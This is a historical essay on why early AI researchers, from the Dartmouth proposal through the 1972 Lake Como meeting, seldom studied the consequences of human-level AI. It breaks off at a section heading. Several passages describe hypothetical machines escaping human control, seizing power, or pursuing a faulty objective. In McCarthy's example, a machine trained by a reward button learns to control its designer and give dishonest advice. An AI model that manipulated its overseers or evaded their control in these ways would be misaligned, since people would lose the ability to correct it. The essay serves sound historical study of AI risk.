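# Why AI researchers for decades seldom asked what would follow if they built human-level machines

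## The question, the silence and the explanations offered

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people need intelligence to do. Its founders named the field in 1955 and aimed to build machines as capable as people. For most of the next sixty years, the field's papers, conferences and textbooks contained little about what would happen if the work succeeded. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *If We Succeed* (2022), described the question as "seldom considered in the AI literature". *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of research on the risks of language models, similarly says that researchers in the early decades improved algorithms and solved specific tasks but largely did not address long-term safety.

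The reasons AI researchers seldom asked what would follow if they succeeded are in dispute. Some explanations are close to accusations, for instance that researchers feared for their grants or reputations. Others are closer to a defence, since a scientist who believes that success is a century away may reasonably work on other questions.

### The goal and the terms

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) set out the goal in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for two months and ten men to work on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of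 these in a summer.

The proposal lists seven topics for study, including neural networks and creativity, but not what would follow from success. A request to fund a summer project would not usually discuss that, so the omission proves little by itself. However, the fifth topic is self-improvement, which the proposers expected of any truly intelligent machine and thought worth studying in the abstract. That topic could easily have led them to ask where the improvement would stop.

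Human-level AI means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Russell uses the term general-purpose AI for systems that can quickly learn to perform well in any task environment where people perform well. He calls this the field's goal since its inception and cites a 1957 forecast by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its pioneers, that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". In the 2000s, researchers adopted the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for much the same thing, to distinguish their aim from work on single tasks.

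Definitions of human-level AI differ in strictness, which matters when people forecast when it will arrive. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) reproduces one from a survey of machine-learning researchers, under which "high-level machine intelligence" arrives only when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A machine could match people at every intellectual task and still not meet this definition because it cost too much.

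An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that begins once a machine can design better machines. The British mathematician I. J. Good put forward the idea in the mid-1960s. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be a better designer still, and so on. Hackaday's *Musing On AI From 1964* (2026) identifies the smart machine that designs a smarter one as a theme of Good's paper. Russell's *The Future of AI*, slides for a 2013 conference panel, quotes Good's best-known line, that the first machine to surpass people in this way is "the last invention that man need ever make".

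An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fell sharply after researchers failed to keep their promises. The main ones were in the mid-1970s and from the late 1980s to the early 1990s. A benchmark is a fixed task, with shared data and a score, that researchers use to compare their systems.

The consequences question is what would happen to people and society if the field reached human-level AI or went beyond it. It covers benefits as well as dangers. Russell calculates that if general-purpose AI raised everyone on Earth to a respectable rich-country standard of living, world output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. He also quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that machines would soon outstrip human powers and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control".

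### Four kinds of silence

People who complain about the field's silence mean at least four different things by it, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Some researchers never thought about what would follow if they succeeded. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) suggests that even an intelligent researcher may form no opinion on the social significance of the work, because it lies outside his or her professional domain. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, offers some support for this, finding that those least familiar with work on AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. But the finding concerns experts of the 2020s, when there was already a literature on AI safety, and the causation could run in either direction, because people who see no danger have little reason to read about it.

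Other researchers may have thought about the question and kept quiet. Published papers don't show this kind of reticence, so evidence of it has to come from letters, memoirs, interviews and anonymous questionnaires. Critch and Krueger, who looked for reasons why so little technical writing dealt with the risk of human extinction from AI, point out that most work relevant to that risk is also relevant to smaller safety problems. Researchers tend to explain such work by its smaller uses, which are more concrete. This is a milder form of reticence, and it means that counting only explicit mentions would overstate the neglect.

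Deferral means granting that the question matters but holding that it is too early to work on it. The field was not completely silent even in its second decade. In 1972, ten researchers and associates met on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work, and Powell (2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*. A researcher who defers the question has spoken about it, but no research follows, so anyone who later searches the journals will find the same gap as if nobody had raised it.

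Dismissal means raising the question of consequences in order to reject it. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* collects many examples, including the charge that the whole subject "has no basis in reality, but is mere science fiction". A dismissal backed by an argument is an answer to the question, right or wrong, but dismissing the question can also be a way to avoid thinking about it.

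The boundaries depend on motive, so they are hard to draw from outside. Someone who says "too early" may believe it, or may be keeping quiet about a worry for other reasons. Powell calls such claims by the 1972 participants "disingenuous". If she is right, some of the apparent deferral was closer to reticence.

### Full success and partial success

Researchers said more about machines well short of human level. A machine can take a clerk's job, read private mail or guide a weapon without matching people in every ability. Russell lists surveillance, disinformation, autonomous weapons and the loss of human roles in the economy among the concerns that AI already raises. He separates these from his own subject, which is what would follow if the field built human-level machines.

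Scholars wrote about these nearer concerns early on. Powell notes that Simon and Minsky both contributed to a 1964 volume on computing and society. In *Social implications of intelligent machines*, based on a chapter of her own book, the philosophy and psychology professor Boden (1977) could already review a body of scholarship on the ethical and social issues. Research papers were different. Critch and Krueger quote a 2018 statement in which a group of computer scientists accused their colleagues of looking at their own work through "rose-colored glasses", like doctors who write up the benefits of a treatment and leave out every side effect. That complaint covers harms of all sizes, so while "discussed more" fairly describes books and meetings, it is much more doubtful for technical papers.

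Powell and Russell disagree about which of the two subjects the field neglected. Powell holds that researchers in 1972 looked too narrowly at a future of human-comparable machines, and that many today are so preoccupied with AGI that they overlook the harms that may occur along the way. Critch and Krueger argue that an AI system could endanger humanity without ever reaching human-level intelligence, so partial success need not mean minor harm.

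### The explanations and what each predicts

Most of the explanations sound plausible on their own, but they are more useful when each is tied to something checkable, such as when the silence began, who stayed silent and what else those people left out.

| Explanation | The claim | What one should find if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of AI winters | Researchers had lost money and standing over grand promises, so they stopped talking about the ultimate goal and its consequences | The silence begins or deepens after funding cuts |
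| Cost to reputation | Speculation about human-level machines made a researcher look unserious | Private concern exceeds public concern, and people with secure positions speak first |
| Benchmark culture | A paper earned its place by a better score, and nothing else counted | Papers omit consequences of every kind, near harms included |
| Belief in remoteness | Success was too far off to be worth studying | The silence tracks stated forecasts: people who expect success soon discuss it more |
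| Machines only do as told | A program carries out its programmer's orders, so the machine itself poses no separate problem | Researchers who discuss harm at all blame users and owners |
| AI will answer the question | Intelligent machines will help to work out their own consequences | The people most confident of success are the readiest to postpone |
| Link with science fiction | The subject belonged to novels and films, and serious people kept away | Researchers avoid the subject most when sensational coverage is heaviest |
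| Self-interest | Careers and budgets depended on the work going on | Researchers advertise benefits and omit harms, and speak more freely once they have left |

The winters and the belief in remoteness are hard to separate as explanations. *Large Language Model Safety* treats them as one process, in which researchers learned from the slump that autonomous AI was harder and further off than they had supposed. On that account, the cuts and the longer forecasts came together, so a silence that deepened in the later 1970s would fit either explanation. Researchers who lost their grants but stayed optimistic would help to separate the two. Both explanations can also be tested against the years before any cuts. In 1957 Simon and Newell thought success was near and no winter had yet come, so both explanations predict open discussion, and silence at that date would count against both.

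Forecasts can also be too vague to test anything. In a 1977 interview that Russell quotes, John McCarthy, whose name comes first on the Dartmouth proposal, put the wait for human-level machines at "five to 500 years". A range that wide is consistent with almost any level of interest in the consequences of building them.

Papers' treatment of near-term harms can help show whether concern for reputation or benchmark culture better explains the silence. A researcher in the 1990s might have looked eccentric for writing about machines that take over, but hardly for writing that a speech recogniser could be used for wiretapping. If papers leave out harms like wiretapping too, habit explains the omission better than embarrassment does. But the habit may predate benchmarks and extend beyond the fields that use them. Critch and Krueger attribute it to computer science as a whole, which they say has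 lacked a culture of evaluating in print the harm that new technologies might do. Papers from before benchmarks became common would show whether benchmarks created the habit or only preserved it.

Some people still believe that machines only do as they are told. In *There is no rogue AI, only rogue program directors*, a reader's letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, May (2026) recalls working with an early computer at UCLA in the mid-1950s, when the watchword was "garbage in, garbage out". May applies the same rule to today's AI and holds the executives who direct the programming responsible for what comes out. The letter is a lay reader's opinion and cannot establish what researchers believed. Its argument also doesn't settle what would follow from building human-level machines. Russell argues that people cannot state their objectives completely and correctly, and that a highly capable machine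 doing as it is told is enough to cause a catastrophe if its objective is faulty. A researcher who correctly believed that programs only do as they are told could therefore still have been wrong to conclude that there was nothing to study.

McCarthy stated most clearly the view that AI will answer the question. In a speech he planned for the 1972 meeting, which Powell found in the archives, he wrote that "with AI we will understand the consequences of alternate policies much better". Believing that success is far off also leads to delay, but someone who believes that should become interested as it approaches. Someone who expects the machine to do the analysis has a reason to wait until it exists. The obvious weakness of this second view is that the help arrives after the decision to build.

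*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces recognition of the danger to fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, decades before Turing and other scientists took it up. Critch and Krueger think this origin, and the press's later taste for the same imagery, deterred some academics. But such fiction can also attract people. In *Rule by automation*, Szalai reviews a 2026 book by the historian Jill Lepore, who accuses the technology industry's leaders of "reading cautionary tales as instruction manuals". Her targets are billionaires, not university researchers, but her charge suggests that knowing such stories need not make anyone cautious or quiet.

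Self-interest is the hardest of the eight explanations to refute, because almost anyone who kept silent had something to gain by it. It also overlaps with the memory of the AI winters, which is self-interest tied to a particular period. The two can be distinguished in good times, because researchers who feared only another collapse should have relaxed as money returned and the memory faded, while those protecting their livelihoods would have had more to protect.

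## 1950 to 1969: early warnings and the replies they got

Three mathematicians publicly asked what would happen if machines came to outthink people: Alan Turing in 1951, Norbert Wiener in 1960 and I. J. Good in several papers between 1959 and 1965. AI researchers can hardly have missed all of this, since one of the best known of them wrote a rebuttal of Wiener, and Good spoke at one of their meetings. The first AI winter cannot explain why so few of them took up the subject in these years, because it did not come until the mid-1970s.

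### Wiener's two arguments

Turing gave his warning in a radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), as a guest on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC produced in Manchester. His line about machines taking control comes from this talk. He expected intelligent computers to learn and to improve their own capabilities, and he said that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). The passage is short, and a radio talk is easy to overlook ten years later.

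Wiener was harder to overlook. He taught mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) appeared in *Science*, one of the most widely read scientific journals.

Wiener first argued that a machine could escape human control by acting faster than people could understand what it was doing, even if it was no more intelligent than they were. He granted that people might in principle comprehend any machine they built, but they might do so long after it had finished its task, when criticism was no use. People control things by watching and correcting them, so a working off switch is not enough if nobody knows when to press it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are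 sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel the position of his limbs.

Wiener's other argument was that a machine might pursue the goal it was given instead of the one its owners wanted. A bottle factory programmed only to maximize output may bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. His graver example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so its designers would have to use war games, and the rules for winning a game might not match what the country wanted. The machine could then win by those rules and destroy the country in doing so. Wiener wrote that people who start a process they can't interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

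Wiener cited a checkers (draughts) program as evidence that machines could already surprise their makers. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and mobility, each with a fixed weight. A learning program also reviews its past games and changes the weights to fit the games it won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could clearly beat their programmers. He therefore rejected outright the belief, which he attributed to the man in the street, that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it".

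### Samuel's refutation

Four months later Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the best-known checkers program, defended that belief in the same journal, in a reply he called a refutation. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the core of it. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. It can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed, and apart from occasional malfunctions "nothing comes out which has not been put in". The machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or subsidiary intentions that it derives from them by rules the programmer also laid down. Samuel concluded that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

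The claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in is true if it means that everything a computer does follows from its program and its data, and Wiener's argument is consistent with that. But Samuel's own program disproves the stronger reading, that a computer does nothing its programmer did not foresee. Samuel chose the factors and wrote the rules for learning, but he did not choose the weights the program arrived at.

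Burck's *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) reported that Samuel's checkers program by then beat him consistently. Samuel said its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years. He meant this to show that the machine had no superior insight, but he also conceded most of Wiener's argument from speed, since nobody can check years of analysis during a game.

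Wiener's argument from purpose also does not need a machine with a will, and his bottle factory has none. In the W. W. Jacobs story that Wiener retells, a talisman grants a man's wish for £200, and the money arrives as compensation for the death of his son. The harm in such stories comes from literal obedience. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions describes the same mechanism quite accurately, but he did not ask whether the programmer would approve of every intention the machine derived.

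Samuel's criticism was fair for one part of Wiener's article. Wiener compared intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who dominates his Roman master, and said that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. The comparison assumes that machines, like slaves, have wishes of their own, which Samuel denied. But Wiener's arguments from speed and purpose stand without the comparison.

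Wiener and Samuel largely agreed about who would be to blame. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said that the danger was intellectual laziness and that people who left everything to machines would be responsible for the result. If machines did outsmart man, he said, it would be suicide and not assassination. But he repeated that a computer with the wrong criterion of victory could "win the war technically and destroy everything". Wiener saw human responsibility as a reason to study what machines might do with their instructions, while Samuel took it as a reason to stop worrying about the machine.

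Samuel kept his position, although his view of what machines could do changed. Burck reports that in 1964 Samuel expected programs to write other programs and even design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. He allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because too little was known about how the brain's cells connect.

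By March 1981 Samuel no longer relied on the brain's complexity. In draft comments on an older paper by Wiener, he wrote that much of this complexity served biological needs that a computer does not have (Samuel, 1981). Electronic components had meanwhile become vastly smaller, and he expected computers to take over many tasks that Wiener had thought beyond them. He still described Wiener's later writing as an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", and in one draft he accused Wiener's followers of blaming the computer for man's failings. He had greatly raised his estimate of what machines could do without changing his estimate of the danger, which suggests that his confidence rested mainly on seeing the machine as an instrument, and much less on a belief that powerful machines were far off.

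### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Wiener thought the brain would remain better than the machine at some level for a long time, while Good asked what would happen when it was no longer better at any level. In a 1959 research report for IBM, Good wrote that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", which might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

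In 1962 Good, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, set out a path to such a machine:

1. The main difficulty is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard.
2. If engineers can do that, they can probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, at many times the expense.
3. A small further percentage of the cost buys the latent intelligence of the baby Newton, or better.
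4. People then educate the machine, teach it how it is constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.
5. Science then develops far faster than any science has before, and human scientists may have to take a back seat.

Good's guess for when all this would happen was 1978. The weak point in his argument is the step from one improved machine to an explosion, which requires machines to get better at finding improvements faster than improvements get harder to find. Good saw part of this difficulty. He conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. In a note he added that a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might have organisational problems that could not be solved. He also wondered whether a selfish machine would refuse to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead,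 for example by growing larger.

The 1962 essay is more cheerful than the 1959 report. Good expected the machines to eliminate disease, which would cause overpopulation, and to design efficient robots, which would cause unemployment. He thought they could make political and economic suggestions to compensate for these problems. He singled out the danger of conflict between machines, so he wanted a single one controlled by the United Nations. If the Americans and the Russians each built one, he wrote, the machines would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to join together.

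Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at all intellectual work. He opened by saying that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. People often quote his famous sentence about the last invention that man need ever make without its condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good found it curious that people outside science fiction so seldom made this point.

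The condition is demanding. Good expected the machine to tell people how to control it, and did not propose that they work this out before building it. John McCarthy wrote down a similar hope for the 1972 meeting. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) complained that Good had seen the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The complaint is fair to the 1965 paper, though less so to the 1959 report. Most of the 1965 paper is about how a brain or a machine might represent meaning. The introduction and the section on the machine's value take up about six of its more than fifty pages.

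AI researchers had opportunities to hear Good's argument. He based the paper on talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, one of them in the artificial intelligence sessions of a general meeting of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, according to the acknowledgements reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Participants in the 1972 meeting on Lake Como also read the paper.

### Forecasts of early success

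Many leading researchers in these years thought they would succeed soon. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, discover an important new mathematical theorem and write music of aesthetic value. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would be computer programs or statements about them. Burck reported in October 1964 that Simon stood by the forecast.

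A chess champion is still a long way from human-level AI, but Simon and his colleague Allen Newell also told people to expect a program that would do practically everything a human brain can do. Burck gives no date for this prediction. Simon gave one in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), where he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Burck reports that Marvin Minsky of MIT expected computers to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years, and to hold a reasonable conversation in perhaps ten. In *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967), Minsky expected people to largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

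Neither a belief that human-level machines were remote nor the memory of failure explains why the optimists seldom asked what would follow from building them. Someone who in 1965 expected machines to do all human work by 1985 could not consistently say that the consequences were too remote to study. These men also had not yet learned caution from a funding collapse, because researchers were punished for such forecasts only later.

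The inference does not apply to every AI researcher. John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT compared AI researchers to pioneers on the edge of a new continent who had so far tested their axes on twigs, and added that the continent might be two light-years across. Researchers who thought human-level machines might be that far off could reasonably have put off asking what would follow from building them.

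The optimists also discussed some consequences. Simon wrote about management and work. In a note on automation that followed Good's essay in the same 1962 volume, Selfridge proposed paying the unemployed so well that people would give up half their pay to have a job. Burck quotes Minsky, who believed that an age was beginning which "will quite possibly be dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines". But it was Good and Wiener, neither of them primarily an AI researcher, who went on to ask what such domination would involve.

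### Obedient tools

Samuel's view of the machine was widespread. Good recalled hearing at one computing symposium after another that a computer does only what its program tells it to do, except when it goes wrong. He thought this was useful to tell beginners about early computers, but less apt now that programs could play draughts and find proofs their programmers would not have thought of. Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, told U.S. News & World Report that a computer in irresponsible hands was dangerous in the way a knife is, and that nobody would ban knives.

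Samuel and Fano both thought the danger came from the user, as we would expect if researchers didn't study the machine itself because they believed it was obedient. This explanation has the most direct evidence of any for these years, because researchers gave it as their reason.

Samuel's reason for thinking machines safe does not explain Newell and Simon's lack of interest in the danger. He had told his opponents that they must believe either in magic or in the mechanical nature of human beings, and Newell and Simon more or less accepted that human beings are mechanical. As Burck reports their view, a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer, since genes program him at birth and experience does the rest. They also argued that creativity need not always reside in the programmer, because a program that changed itself in the light of experience might one day produce what they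 called effective surprise, even in its creator. They expected success sooner than Samuel did.

### A field on the defensive

AI researchers in the 1960s had to answer critics who called their goal impossible or sinister. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field in a December 1965 paper and later argued, among other things, that a computer-controlled mechanical arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied that the arm's speed was a routine technical problem. Burck's article opens with Frankenstein and the sorcerer's apprentice, and he notes that many researchers shuddered at the name "artificial intelligence" because it provoked emotional reactions.

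Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much early work on computing, addressed this hostility in his essay *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, with the stated aim of improving the climate for research. He asked sceptics only to tolerate the attempt to find out whether machines could think, not to agree that they could. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman included the essay in *Computers and Thought* (1963), the first major anthology of AI research, so others evidently shared his concerns.

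Researchers in this position had an obvious motive to avoid talk of machines taking over, which would have confirmed the public's worst ideas about them, but the evidence that they acted on it is only circumstantial. Armer's essay shows that researchers felt hostility, not that any of them hid a worry about human-level machines. Minsky and Simon did not act like people afraid of alarming the public. They announced that machines would soon match or dominate human beings. The need to defend the field explains the tone of the replies to critics better than it explains why researchers seldom raised the subject themselves. When David Johnson and Arthur Kobler warned in *Science* that military computers might react too fast for their nominal commanders, some computer people complained, according to Burck, that the pair assumed computer owners were vastly stupid.

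Wiener had a different explanation, which applied to scientists in general. He wrote in the 1960 article that science develops so slowly that fifty years of it are like a day in an individual's life. A scientist, in his view, sees only a small part of the process and must make a difficult effort of imagination to judge where it leads. This may well describe Kelly and Selfridge, but it hardly describes Simon, who expected the whole process to be complete within twenty years.

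### A failure of imagination

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also noted that most of the optimists who believed human-level AI was close did not consider machines that would go beyond it. He suggested that imagining human-level machines had exhausted their capacity to speculate.

Bostrom suggests, as a figure of speech rather than a documented finding, that the pioneers could not imagine machines advancing beyond human level. The record from the 1960s mostly contradicts this. The Dartmouth proposal had already listed self-improvement among its topics in 1955. Simon looked forward to computers that would solve countless problems too ill-structured for people. Samuel, the least speculative of the group, described machines that design more powerful machines, but he saw no danger in them because he concluded that man, as the originator, would "necessarily be on top".

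## 1970 to 1976: researchers raise the question and put it off

In the early 1970s some AI researchers asked what would follow if they succeeded, and mostly decided that the answer could wait. They asked most directly in June 1972, at a meeting that Donald Michie organised at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. Michie directed the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at the University of Edinburgh. He had been a code breaker at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, when he was a close friend of his colleague I. J. Good, and had then worked as a geneticist.

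### Ten men at Villa Serbelloni

The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, paid for the meeting and hosted it at its conference centre from 11 to 15 June, after almost two years of correspondence with Michie. Powell identifies the ten participants from the foundation's papers. Five came from universities and four from the laboratories of Xerox, IBM and Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Powell found John McCarthy among the expert speakers, although Margaret Boden had written in a 2016 book that he refused to take part. Powell places McCarthy at MIT, but he was by then at Stanford and wrote to Michie from there that April.

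William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group badly needed "social anthropologists, political scientists, and philosophers". One psychologist, Michie's wife Jean Hayes Michie, was present, but Olson counted her among the wives, and Powell cannot trace anything she contributed.

Michie first planned to call the conference *The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker*, but ended up with *The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research*. Powell considers the change significant, because researchers at a conference on responsibility would have had to discuss what they owed to other people, while at one on implications they could discuss what they expected to happen, including the benefits. There may be a more innocent explanation, since the new title closely follows that of a 1971 paper, *Social implications of intelligent machines*, which Michie had sent to the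 foundation to win its support.

The psychologist Richard Gregory, a former colleague of Michie's at Edinburgh, wrote that paper but did not travel to Lake Como. He thought the most important questions were perhaps about the ethics of responsibility. He argued that measuring outcomes could not settle whether to have a machine serve as a judge. He also warned that large effects can have origins nobody notices. In his example, horse-drawn buses led to poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the people who lived there fell ill.

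The group also had Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine, two technical papers that do not discuss society, and an article by Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who objected to relying on computer scientists to protect the public from computers. Michie did not include Wiener's 1960 article from *Science*.

Cordell Green of Stanford wrote an outline of the discussion, which he never published. He listed these dangers:

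- People might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines.
- They might lose control of systems too complex for anyone to understand.
- Autonomous networks might run cities without regard for human values.
- Machine intelligence might provide "aids for political megalomaniacs".
- Better means of watching, persuading and coercing citizens might make a democracy tyrannical.
- Countries might enter "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence".

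Powell considers the group quite accurate. Her complaint that they looked only at machines comparable to humans seems too harsh, since much less capable machines could pose most of the dangers on Green's list.

The participants were less willing to consider restraint. They discussed state monitoring of access to large databases, but most of their remedies were technical, such as research on programs that understand other programs. They also discussed whether people might merge with intelligent computer systems to form "mixed societies", and Green recorded this as controversial instead of listing it among the dangers.

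Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), published in *Nature*, gave a milder account of the meeting. The one danger he described was that city dwellers might come to depend on systems nobody could fully understand or control. He did not mention megalomaniacs, coercion or international competition, and he followed the danger with a paragraph of benefits, including computer aids for composers and for hobbyists who wanted to build their own houses. He may have been short of space, because he described the meeting in a few paragraphs at the end of a long technical review. But anyone who relied on the published account would have thought the participants less worried than they were.

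At the end the group signed a joint conclusion, which they shared with the foundation. They accepted that "a wide range of increasingly important social consequences" already followed from computing and automation. They called for no action and wrote that machine intelligence needed more time to develop to any significant degree.

### McCarthy's reasons for waiting

McCarthy had explained in a letter to Michie dated 21 April 1972, seven weeks before the meeting, why he thought waiting was reasonable. Powell calls the letter a planned speech, and McCarthy did begin it with the position he would take at Serbelloni.

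McCarthy thought it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way. He thought this might take five years or five hundred, because it required fundamental discoveries and perhaps another Newton or Einstein. He did not expect people and machines to remain equals for long, since a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers. Good had reached a similar conclusion by supposing that machines would design better machines, while McCarthy's argument assumed only that hardware would improve.

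None of this suggests there was plenty of time, but McCarthy still concluded that policy on human-level AI "can wait till we know more about it".

One of McCarthy's reasons was that machines were unlikely to develop human goals such as freedom or power, because somebody would have to deliberately program them in. He thought it would be easier and better to have machines tell people how to reach their own goals within set constraints. Yet later in the same letter he described a machine that would seek control without being programmed to want it. Its designer trains it by pressing a reward button whenever it does well. The machine learns to do whatever gets the button pressed, and it may find controlling the designer easier than catering to his whims, even if it doesn't value power for its own sake. Wiener had warned about machines with the wrong purpose, and McCarthy saw that a machine might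 also try to control the person who rewards it.

This did not alarm him, because he thought, correctly, that the attempts at such machines in 1972 were too primitive to be dangerous. He also thought people were more likely to reach human-level AI by first understanding the nature of intelligence and then programming a computer accordingly.

His case for waiting depends mostly on that expectation. If researchers have to understand intelligence before they can build the machine, they will know much more about the consequences by the time they must choose a policy, but if they can build a machine that improves itself in ways they do not follow, they may have to choose while still ignorant. McCarthy allowed for this possibility and said it might be dangerous without precautions. As Powell notes, the field later largely replaced the symbolic programs of the 1970s, whose rules people wrote, with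 neural networks, which learn from examples. McCarthy could hardly have foreseen that change, but he had already described both routes and could have asked what precautions the one he thought less likely would need.

He also suggested that anyone who had an intelligent system should ask it, as one of the first questions, what the consequences of different policies on its use would be. This would work only if the machine gave honest advice, which a machine that had learned to manipulate its designer would not do. There might also be little time to consult the machine if McCarthy was right about the next generation of computer.

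McCarthy considered the objection that scientists should not use AI to make discoveries, just as mountaineers do not land on the summit by helicopter. He answered that humanity had too many urgent problems to give up any method that might help. That is a good reason to continue the research, but researchers could study its consequences without stopping it.

McCarthy thought the greatest unknown was how AI would affect human motivation. He wondered whether people would still have anything to discover, or any wish to occupy the galaxy, once they had full knowledge and power limited only by physical law. He thought the near-term effects of existing AI were no different in kind from those of other gains in productivity, and would matter less to society than the coming home computer terminal. For several decades he was right about the home terminal. He therefore doubted the conference would be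 useful, and told Michie they might just waste each other's time.

A better argument for waiting than any of these was that nobody in 1972 knew how a human-level machine would work, so researchers who tried to make one safe might have spent years on the wrong kind of machine. This was a stronger reason to postpone detailed engineering than to postpone general questions, because McCarthy could state the problem of the reward button in a single sentence without knowing how to build the machine.

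### A poll of 67 computer scientists

Michie gave the participants at Serbelloni the same questionnaire on the first day and the last. According to Powell, he asked them to estimate, on a scale from five to fifty years, when machines would approach the intelligence of adult humans. He also asked whether human intellectual and cultural life would improve, atrophy or stay the same, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over".

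In the same year, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field answered these questions, and Michie published a summary in his *Nature* article. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reads his graph as showing that they divided roughly evenly between expecting human-level machines in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents and puts the median at 50 years, longer than in almost all later surveys. She notes that there seem to have been only five options, so people who expected it to take 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

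Most respondents expected success to enhance human culture. About half of those who replied rated the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs as "negligible". Most of the others chose "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

Nearly half of the people who answered therefore saw at least a substantial risk, but no research programme on the subject followed. However, Michie did not report how many people skipped the question or what "substantial" meant to them, and AI Impacts could not establish whether he ran the poll himself. Some respondents might have thought a takeover quite likely, but only long after they had retired. They also may not have given the danger much thought before they were asked about it.

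The poll also helps to separate two explanations for the field's silence, the memory of AI winters and the belief that success was remote. Two-thirds of the respondents expected to wait 50 years or more, and they answered in 1972, before the main funding cuts of the mid-1970s. Many researchers therefore thought success was far off before they had lost much money. It is less clear whether any of them had changed their minds since 1965, when Herbert Simon expected machines to do all human work within twenty years. Simon was a leader of the field speaking in public, and Grace notes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than surveys, so ordinary researchers may never have shared his forecast.

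Firschein, Fischler and two colleagues, from Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, presented *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in August 1973. The paper includes a table that appears to repeat the data in Michie's article, and Grace found that a later collection of AI forecasts had counted the two as separate surveys. The researchers also ran their own study using the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire over several rounds and see a summary of one another's answers in between. They described hypothetical products that AI might lead to and asked when each would reach the prototype and commercial stages, and whether its applications were possible and desirable.

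Like McCarthy, Firschein and colleagues thought existing machines were still far from human-level intelligence, but they did not conclude that the subject could wait. They argued that understanding what machine intelligence could do and how it might affect society became more important as applications grew more sophisticated and influential. Their paper, presented at one of the field's own conferences, addressed the consequences of machine intelligence, although their experts judged particular products more than machines that could do everything.

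### Was "too early" an excuse?

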